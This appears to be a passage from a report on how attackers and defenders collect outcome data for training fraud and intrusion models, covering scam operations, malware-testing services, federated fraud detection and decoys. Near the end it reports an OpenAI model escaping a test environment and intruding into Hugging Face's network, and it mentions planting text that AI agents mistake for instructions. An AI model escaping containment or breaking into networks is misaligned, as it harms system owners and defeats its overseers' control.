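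Some of this outcome data passed between separate businesses. The call centres bought the names of interested people from marketers, called affiliates, who ran the fake advertisements. OCCRP reports that affiliates earned a fee for each person who made a first deposit, and Qurium estimates that the larger operation paid them at least $11 million in 12 months. To calculate the fees, the call centres and affiliates have to agree on who made a deposit. Qurium's *Tell of Spring* explains that affiliate networks track this with software that they share only in private.

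An affiliate network that supplies several call centres could learn which advertisements bring in paying victims across all of them. This is the clearest exception to Herley's argument, and it arises because the marketer and the call centre are supplier and customer, not rivals. The labels may still be incomplete, because a call centre saves money when it hides a deposit from the affiliate.

OCCRP found no evidence of a connection between the two operations. The larger one may not want to pool its data, because doing so would mostly help a competitor. The sampling error in an estimated success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so combining data on the 27,000 victims with data on the 6,000 would reduce the larger operation's error by only about 10% and the smaller one's by more than half.

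Scam platforms that appear to be competitors can belong to the same network. OCCRP's *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* reports that customers had withdrawn about 10% of their money from some of these platforms and about 2% from the rest. Reporters could compare these rates using leaked data, and so could anyone in the network with access to the same files. The comparison might help people in the network work out whether letting victims withdraw a little money leads to larger deposits.

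The romance-baiting compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied are also large enough to collect such records, but much less is known about what they write down and keep.

### Leaked records from intruders

Ransomware groups, which lock an organisation's files and demand payment, also work like firms. Many of them rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins and share the ransom. Internal chats leaked from one group, Conti, in 2022 showed that it had salaried staff and managers. A database leaked from another group, LockBit, in May 2025 included thousands of messages from negotiations with victims. A group that takes a share of each ransom has to know who paid, so it can label its negotiations reliably. But its negotiation records are much less useful for training a model to break in, because negotiations begin only after a successful break-in and the records therefore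 leave out affiliates' failed attempts.

A leak from the phishing group Diesel Vortex covers more of the steps. According to The Record's *Phishing operation with links to Russia, Armenia compromised Western cargo companies*, the group stole logins from freight companies over five months, until researchers found its code in a folder it had left open to the internet. The leaked database listed 75,000 targeted email addresses, according to GetTransport. FreightWaves' *Russian cybercrime ring targeted freight firms in US, Europe, report says* reports 1,649 unique stolen logins, and IT Brief UK reports 35 recorded attempts at check fraud.

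Diesel Vortex could have learned a fair amount from 1,649 stolen logins about which messages worked. Although its operation was sophisticated, it had little data on what made a stolen login profitable. It had only 35 examples from the step closest to payment, and those were attempts, not confirmed payments. The investigators couldn't measure the full losses from the database either.

### Services that test malware

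Malware makers can pay to find out whether antivirus programs detect their files, which is one kind of outcome label. AVCheck let customers run files through several antivirus programs before an attack without alerting the antivirus companies, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. The Record's *International operation takes down cryptor* reports that Dutch police called it one of the largest services of its kind. Authorities seized it in May 2025, along with sites that disguised malware to make it harder to detect (Dissent, 2025, *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*).

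Each test shows whether an antivirus program detects a file, so customers quickly learn, with little doubt, which files fail and which succeed. These results could serve as a verifiable reward for training a model. The owner of such a service could also keep the results of every customer's tests, though the reports on AVCheck don't mention its owners doing so.

The verdict is a proxy for a successful attack. It doesn't show whether anyone will open the file or whether security staff will notice what the file does afterwards. It also goes out of date when antivirus companies update their products. Customers who pooled years of these results would have a large dataset about getting past one layer of defence, but much of it would be about product versions that nobody uses any more.

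### Tools spread more easily than results

Companies that sell fraud prevention often say that criminals share information freely while their victims don't. The claim helps sell services that pool banks' data, and these cases only partly support it.

Criminals share tools and techniques. For *Svindelsentralen* (2026), reporters at Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, posed as a novice scammer and spent four weeks on a scam course. The Hacker News (2026) reports that about 500 criminals used a store that sold the W3LL phishing kit until American and Indonesian authorities shut it down. Lexfo traced three phishers who had all built their systems from publicly available code. Lists of possible victims are also common. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes a fraudster's server that held phone numbers, tools for checking which ones belonged to account holders, and expanded records on the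 people behind them. Such lists help a scammer decide whom to contact, but they don't record who paid.

There is much less evidence that attackers tell each other how often they fail. A course can teach a script without giving its success rate, which the teacher may not know. Sellers benefit from exaggerating their successes and have no reason to publish their failures. The evidence comes mostly from groups that advertised, leaked or were infiltrated, so it could miss a small circle of criminals who secretly share full records.

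A platform's operators can also pass on what they learn from customers' attacks by improving the tool, without sharing any records. Microsoft noticed that between July and December 2025, Tycoon2FA's web addresses changed from random strings to familiar words such as "cloud" and "survey", probably to seem less suspicious and to get past filters that look for randomness. Every customer benefited from the change, including those with no data of their own. Premise 4, that each attacker has only its own data, can therefore be true but have little practical effect.

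Defenders can read whatever attackers share openly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* makes this point about hacking forums and Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools. It adds that attackers are frequent targets of espionage, so security software on their machines may be especially likely to encounter new techniques and report them to defenders. An openly shared dataset of successful attacks would likewise show defenders what to fix. Sharing hurts attackers less when the weakness is hard to fix, as with hardware flaws. Habits that make people easy to deceive may be just as hard to change.

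### States

An intelligence agency can order its own teams to report their results, so it can pool data without trusting strangers or helping rivals. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes states as having large teams and infrastructure that supports their operations throughout. An agency also risks less by keeping records, because its own country's police won't seize them.

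Pooling could greatly shorten the time attackers need to collect enough data. It takes 400 attempts to tell a 10% success rate from a 20% one. A team that makes 20 attempts a year would need 20 years to collect that many, while 20 such teams could do it together in one. Pooling would work only if the teams faced similar targets, and an agency that attacks a foreign ministry one month and a telephone company the next may not have 400 comparable attempts. Secrecy inside the agency could also keep teams from seeing each other's results.

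Pooling data doesn't help much when attackers are unsure what an operation achieved. If several teams steal planted files and record each theft as a success, the combined data will contain more false successes. An intelligence agency can sometimes check stolen information against other sources, such as intercepted messages or informants, which few criminals have. Premise 4 is therefore least plausible for states. However, less is known about their records than about other attackers', because agencies keep secret how much they check stolen information and train models on the results.

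## Defenders' shared data and their control over attackers' feedback

Defenders need labels as much as attackers do, and they have better ways to get them. When an email provider blocks a scam message, the fraudster may never learn why it went unanswered, but the provider has the message and knows which rule it broke. If a scam works, the victim may report it to a bank. Attackers' messages, payments and log-ins pass through systems that defenders run, so defenders can influence what attackers learn from each attempt.

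### Where defenders get their labels

Most labels for card fraud start with a chargeback, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and asks the bank to reverse it. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) explains that these labels contain errors because some cardholders never notice a fraudulent payment and others dispute payments for reasons unrelated to payment fraud. Investigators also check payments that a detection system has flagged, but they only have time to check a small number. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), a bank may have to wait several days for customers to report the frauds that raised no alert.

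Websites can get weaker labels much faster. In a talk on Facebook's defences, Stein (2011) listed spam reports, hidden posts and rejected friend requests among the company's signals. One rejected request means little, but if most people reject an account's requests, the account is probably sending spam.

Security companies have software on their clients' computers, so they can see when the same attack hits many clients. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the cybersecurity scholar Lennart Maschmeyer argues that this data gives the companies a key advantage in training defensive models. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that defenders can record almost anything on their own networks without having to hide. Once one defender identifies a new attack technique, automatic antivirus updates can quickly spread that information to the others.

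However, defenders often collect more data than their staff can examine, so they throw much of it away. The same work quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his team took the time to know a target's network better than the people who designed it.

### How much pooling helps

Some crimes are nearly impossible for any one defender to detect. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) gives the example of a money launderer who splits a large transfer into hundreds of small ones across a dozen banks. Each bank sees only a few ordinary-looking payments.

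Federated learning lets banks train a model together without exchanging customers' records. Each bank starts with the same model, trains it on its own payments and labels, and sends back only the changed parameters. If bank $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ payments and ends with parameters $w_k$, a coordinator combines them into a new shared model,

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k,$$

and the banks begin another round from there.

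Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested this method with 13 financial institutions on ten million artificial payments (Swift, 2025). The shared model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Google, which worked with Swift on the project, argues that systems limited to one institution's data have difficulty detecting schemes that span several banks. Swift plans a second phase with real payments.

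*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each, of which 0.5–0.6% were fraudulent. It measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Models trained on a single bank's data averaged 0.643. A federated model, trained across the banks without pooling their data, scored 0.903, and a model trained on the pooled data scored 0.925.

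Most of this improvement came from types of fraud that a bank hadn't seen. The researchers gave each bank a different mix of fraud types, so a bank working alone was bound to do badly on the missing ones. Real banks' experience overlaps more, so they would gain less. The researchers also created the frauds from fixed rules, and the simulated criminals didn't adapt.

*Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, a BIS Innovation Hub project with the Bank of England, found a smaller gain. It simulated a national payment system with eight banks, 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. Each bank knew a lot about its own customers. The system's operator could see payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest, and the table gives the percentage of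 all illicit accounts that were among them.

| Schemes | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using operator's scores | Operator without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 52 | 48 | 57 | 8 |
| New | 33 | 31 | 41 | 5 |
| All | 44 | 39 | 49 | 6 |

Sharing the operator's risk scores with banks raised the share of illicit accounts they found by five percentage points. Labels made a much larger difference. The operator found 39% of illicit accounts with a model trained on confirmed cases, and 6% with one that only looked for unusual behaviour. Labels from old schemes were useful even against new ones. The operator would get such labels only if banks reported the results of their investigations, and the project concluded that banks would have to keep reporting them.

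*HybridFL* (2026) divides the information differently, with one organisation holding details of payments and others holding details of the senders and receivers. The joint model did significantly better than a model trained on the payment data alone, but worse than one trained on all the data in one place.

Privacy protection can reduce the gain further. Someone who examines a trained model may be able to infer facts about individual customers, so Roth and colleagues tested adding random noise during training. The federated model's score fell from 0.920 to 0.879 with moderate protection and to 0.791 with strong protection. Even 0.791 was well above what the simulated banks achieved alone.

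### What a blocked payment hides

A bank that blocks a payment never finds out whether it was fraudulent. Its data therefore have selective labels, meaning that only the payments it let through are labeled. For this one attempt, the fraudster has a better label than the bank, because they know that the card was stolen and see at once that the payment failed.

Banks can easily misjudge their own accuracy as a result. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates a bank that treats every application it rejects as a confirmed fraud. The bank believes that it wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, but the true rate is much higher. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) shows how such errors can persist. If a model always rejects a certain group, nobody from that group enters the training data, so retraining doesn't correct the error.

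Blocked payments can outnumber labelled ones. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model trained at eBay on 2.06 million approved payments with labels and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. A language model wrote the program that computed the reward, including a stand-in reward for the blocked payments. The researchers tested the fraud model on data from four later months, using a threshold that caught 80% of fraud by value. Of the money the model blocked, 55.2% was fraudulent, compared with 50.4% for a model trained only on approved payments and 47.1% for the existing risk score.

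The stand-in reward was still a guess, because it relied mainly on a newer model's estimate of how risky each blocked payment was. The test had to use payments with known outcomes, so it couldn't show whether the new model was right about the blocked ones. The improvement also varied. With a threshold that caught 90% of fraud, the model trained only on approved payments did better in three of the four months. Even when the new model caught only 80% of fraud, legitimate payments made up about 45% of the money it blocked.

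A defender can get unbiased labels by letting some suspicious payments through at random, as Chien and colleagues suggest. But if half the blocked money is fraudulent, releasing $1 million of it would cost about $500,000. Having analysts check a random sample is cheaper, though an analyst's verdict is less certain than an outcome.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examined how much work such checks take. Using three public datasets and simulated checks, Deng found that a model could decide 84%, 67% and 81% of cases without a person if fraud didn't change over time. Analysts still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases, because they also checked a sample of the model's decisions. The bank had to wait longer before it could trust the model if analysts did too few checks, while too many used up the time that automation was meant to save.

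Deng also proves that old labels can't guarantee current accuracy unless the bank assumes something about how fraud changes. Two situations can produce the same records up to today, yet all of the model's latest decisions can be right in one and wrong in the other.

Late labels can also make a good system look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a one-day test in which a detection method flagged 466 accounts. Only 81 of them were on a police list of known fraudsters at the time, so the method looked about 17% accurate. The researchers then examined 20 of the other 385 accounts and found that the platform had since deactivated all 20, with case notes consistent with payment fraud. From this sample they estimated that at least 87% of the flagged accounts were fraudulent. The platform's decisions aren't independent proof of fraud, but a manager who saw only the 17% figure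 might have abandoned a method that worked.

### Filtered email and disputed files

Email providers have an easier time because they can keep the messages they block. *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data* (Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) shows why they should. The researchers used about a year of email records from a university research institute and a technology company to try to predict the next day's number of malicious messages, first from all the messages and then from those that remained under increasingly heavy filtering.

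Heavier filtering made predictions worse at both organisations, and did more damage than removing messages at random, though one measure of regularity at the company moved in the opposite direction. The institute's records also counted marketing and bulk mail as malicious, and the researchers filtered out marketing first. Advertisers may keep more regular schedules than people who send viruses, which would make the full record easier to predict. Keeping records of blocked messages still seems worthwhile, because they generally improved predictions of the messages that got through. A company that studies only the attacks that got through misses useful information about failed attempts, as does an attacker who learns only from published successes.

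A defender who keeps a suspicious file still has to work out what it does. An experienced analyst can take hours to weeks to examine one program in detail, according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors work at the security company CrowdStrike. By comparison, a radiologist takes one to 16 minutes to read a scan. Malware makers disguise what their programs do, and even skilled analysts may disagree about the correct label. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so recent labels are much more useful than old ones.

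The maker of the malware already knows what it is for and can quickly find out whether an antivirus program detects it. Labels take the defender more effort to obtain, although the defender has far more files to learn from.

### Why defenders don't share more

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows some processing of personal data without consent, and its preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Panth and Nigam therefore overstate the European rule when they claim that European and Californian privacy laws prohibit banks from exchanging personal data without explicit, continuing consent, which they say is practically impossible to get for routine monitoring. Banks still have to justify what they exchange, and uncertainty about the law may be enough to stop them.

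Raff and colleagues explain that security companies can share malware with little legal risk, but copyright prevents them from sharing a collection of ordinary commercial software. A detection model needs harmless programs as well as malware to learn to tell the two apart. Some countries also require data to stay within their borders, which prevents anyone from building a single worldwide collection. Companies usually share only older or partial detection methods, because the newest ones help them compete.

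Victims have their own reasons not to disclose attacks. *Resolving the cybersecurity Data Sharing Paradox to scale up cybersecurity* (Atapour-Abarghouei, McGough and Wall, 2020) describes a conflict between companies, police and researchers. A company that has suffered a ransomware attack wants to restore its systems without alarming shareholders or informing competitors. Police want to prosecute the attackers and may not own the data that researchers need. One public collection held records of more than 8,000 security incidents, but most came from the team that ran it and a few partners.

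Some people conclude from cases like these that attackers gain more from defenders' failure to share data than they lose from their own lack of it, and there is a good argument for this. Suppose a fraudster attacks 20 banks in turn, and each bank recognises the scam after five customers report it. The fraudster can rob 100 people if the banks share nothing, but only five if they share reports at once. Without sharing, the fraudster also has 100 successes to learn from instead of five, so defenders who don't share help supply the attacker with labels.

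But sharing helps only if it is faster than the attack. If customers take a month to notice the fraud and the fraudster visits all 20 banks in a week, their reports come too late to protect any of the banks. The comparison with criminals is also uneven, because there is much better evidence that criminals share tools than that they share results. Defenders share much of their data automatically through products that many of them buy. They are worse at sharing outcomes that would embarrass them or help a competitor, and criminals probably are too.

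Sharing also creates risks. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, Hoffman (2021) warns that widely used tools and datasets become shared weak points. An input that fools one detection model often fools others trained for the same task, so an attacker can practise on one defender's model before attacking another's. Researchers who took apart a commercial antivirus system found that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. They could get malware past the system by adding one of these sequences to it. Attackers could also join the pool and corrupt a shared model with false data. Roth and colleagues didn't test this because they assumed every bank was honest.

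### Hiding a block from the attacker

An attacker who finds out at once that a defence has blocked an attack can start changing it. Facebook's engineers based a model of their work on this. In Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, they describe attackers with full-time skilled staff, access to hijacked accounts and global networks of hijacked computers. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* sets out the four phases of their model:

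1. In the attack phase, the defender hasn't noticed anything.
2. In the detection phase, the defender has noticed the attack but hasn't yet responded.
3. In the defence phase, the attack no longer works, but the attacker may not know this.
4. In the mutation phase, the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round the defence.

The attacker does harm only in the first two phases, so defenders gain by shortening those and lengthening the others. Suppose an attack runs for 10 hours before the defender stops it, and the attacker needs two hours to change it. If the attacker notices the block immediately, the attack works for 10 of every 12 hours. A two-day delay in noticing reduces that to 10 of every 60 hours, which cuts the harm by four-fifths even if the defender detects the attack no sooner.

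An email provider can hide a block from a fraudster by accepting the fraudulent message and not delivering it. The fraudster then can't tell whether the message was blocked or the recipient wasn't interested. But fraudsters can also send copies to their own accounts and see whether they arrive. To keep the block hidden, the provider would have to recognise those test accounts and deliver the messages there.

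Delay can also hide the cause of a block. If a platform bans fraudulent accounts once a week, a fraudster who has made 50 changes since the last ban can't easily tell which one led to the new ban. The accounts can do more harm while the platform waits, unless it quietly blocks their messages before announcing the ban.

Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of a log-in page that locks after too many wrong passwords. An attacker who guesses once a second can make 86,400 guesses a day, but only about 480 if the page locks for 15 minutes after every five wrong guesses. The attacker still learns whether each guess is right, but gets 180 times less feedback from each account. Such delays also inconvenience legitimate users, a tradeoff that the paper says organisations can choose to accept.

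Silence probably harms honest people more, because they can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Someone whose email disappears may think the recipient ignored it. Silence also harms the defender, because complaints from wrongly blocked people are some of the few labels it can get on its own mistakes. Chien and colleagues recommend recourse, a way for rejected people to change the decision. But a fraudster can also learn what to change from an explanation that helps an honest customer. A bank could tell everyone whose payment it blocks, without giving the reason, and let them prove who they are. A fraudster would still learn that the attempt had failed.

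A recent case shows why it matters whether users know they have been blocked. According to Maschmeyer, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests. The company could see this, so it switched to Chinese open-weight models. If the safeguards had silently given poor answers instead, an attacker would have found them harder to work around, but Hugging Face might have relied on a false analysis during an emergency.

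### Decoy systems

Defenders slow an attacker's learning by withholding feedback, but they can also mislead the attacker with false successes. Suppose one password guess in 1,000 is right, and a log-in page also admits 1% of wrong guesses to a fake account. The attacker would record about ten false successes for every true one. A person who looked around the account might soon notice it was fake, but a program that only counted successful log-ins would learn mostly from false successes.

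Defenders have used decoy computers and files for decades, and planted files kept the Berkeley intruder connected long enough to trace. Hoffman suggests that machine learning could tailor decoys to an attack in progress and reveal more of the attacker's methods. Decoys also give defenders unusually good labels. Honest users have little reason to access a decoy account, so almost any activity there is suspicious, and the defender doesn't have to wait for a victim's report.

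Maschmeyer expects decoys to be especially effective against AI agents. Defenders could give an agent pointless tasks that use up its computing budget, or plant text that it mistakes for instructions. Maschmeyer's article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative gives no figures on how often these decoys work. It also rests partly on the view that AI is bad at deception, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which language models persuaded people better than human scammers or professional canvassers did. Defensive agents can be tricked too, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that an attacker could make one shut down the systems it is supposed to protect.

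### Decoy victims

Herley proposed giving scammers more false positives, people who look like good targets but never pay. A decoy victim replies to the scam and asks questions to keep the scammer busy, and a language model can now write these messages.

The effect could be large when scammers do the work by hand. In Herley's example, one person in 100 is viable and the gain is worth nine times the cost of an attempt. A scammer with 10,000 possible targets would attack about 163 of them and collect from 34, for a profit equal to the cost of about 177 attempts. If defenders added 177 decoys that could pass any test the best victims pass, the profit would disappear, even if the scammer chose targets more carefully.

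Automation reverses much of this. If the cost of an attempt fell a hundredfold, defenders would need more than 80,000 decoys to remove the profit, or over eight for every real person. In Squire's experiment, a simulated conversation between a seller and a buyer cost about 1.5 cents for both sides. A decoy at that price is well worth running if it wastes $20 of a human scammer's time, but if the scammer uses a similar model, both sides spend about the same.

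Scammers could also learn to recognise decoys. Workers in romance-baiting compounds already drop people who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, so a decoy would have to stay enthusiastic. A scammer could also ask for a small payment early on, which a decoy can't make unless the defender funds it. But that request would scare away some real victims, so decoys would still protect people after scammers learned to detect them.

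Decoys may do more lasting damage to scammers' data than to their budgets. If 1% of addresses belonged to decoys that answered every message, detecting a rise in the real reply rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 182,000 messages with each wording instead of 23,500. If decoys made up 0.2% of addresses and answered only the weaker wording, they could reverse the result, because the weaker wording would get replies from 0.30% of recipients and the better one from 0.20%.

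Decoys work only against a scammer who trains on replies. Decoys don't pay, so a scammer who counts only payments can ignore them, but then has far fewer labels. Decoys therefore make it harder to use replies, which are plentiful, as a proxy for payments, which are rare. An email provider is in the best position to run decoys, since it controls many addresses and can see which wordings a scammer is comparing.

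### When fixes are slow

Better data protect people only when somebody acts on the data. Suppose pooling cuts the time to detect an attack from 10 days to 2. If the fix takes 1 more day, people are exposed for 3 days instead of 11, a 73% reduction. If the fix takes 60 days, they are exposed for 62 days instead of 70, only an 11% reduction.

Defenders can respond especially quickly to payment fraud, because a bank can stop a transfer or freeze an account within seconds. But the bank has to be confident enough to do it. In the BIS Innovation Hub's simulation, 73% of the operator's alerts were wrong when it flagged enough accounts to catch about half the criminals, compared with 5% when it flagged the 500 riskiest accounts. Somebody has to investigate those alerts, and honest customers may have to wait. The project's report cites an estimate by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that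 countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds.

Software takes longer to fix. Raff and colleagues note that even small organisations have to decide which flaws matter, install updates and sometimes delay them to keep systems stable. During the delay, a security company may know exactly how an attack works while its clients remain vulnerable. Defenders also have to respond in time once they detect an attack. Maschmeyer reports that Hugging Face noticed the escaped OpenAI model almost instantly, with the help of AI agents. But the model had breached the network, and it carried out 17,600 actions within four days.

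Maschmeyer expects AI to benefit attackers in the short term, while defenders are slow to adopt it, and to favor large defenders later. Large companies have the most data and can pay people to act on it around the clock. Small companies can buy a model trained on everyone's data, but many have no one to respond to its alarms at night. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that a reliable AI agent could investigate and respond for them, which would help them more than another source of labels.
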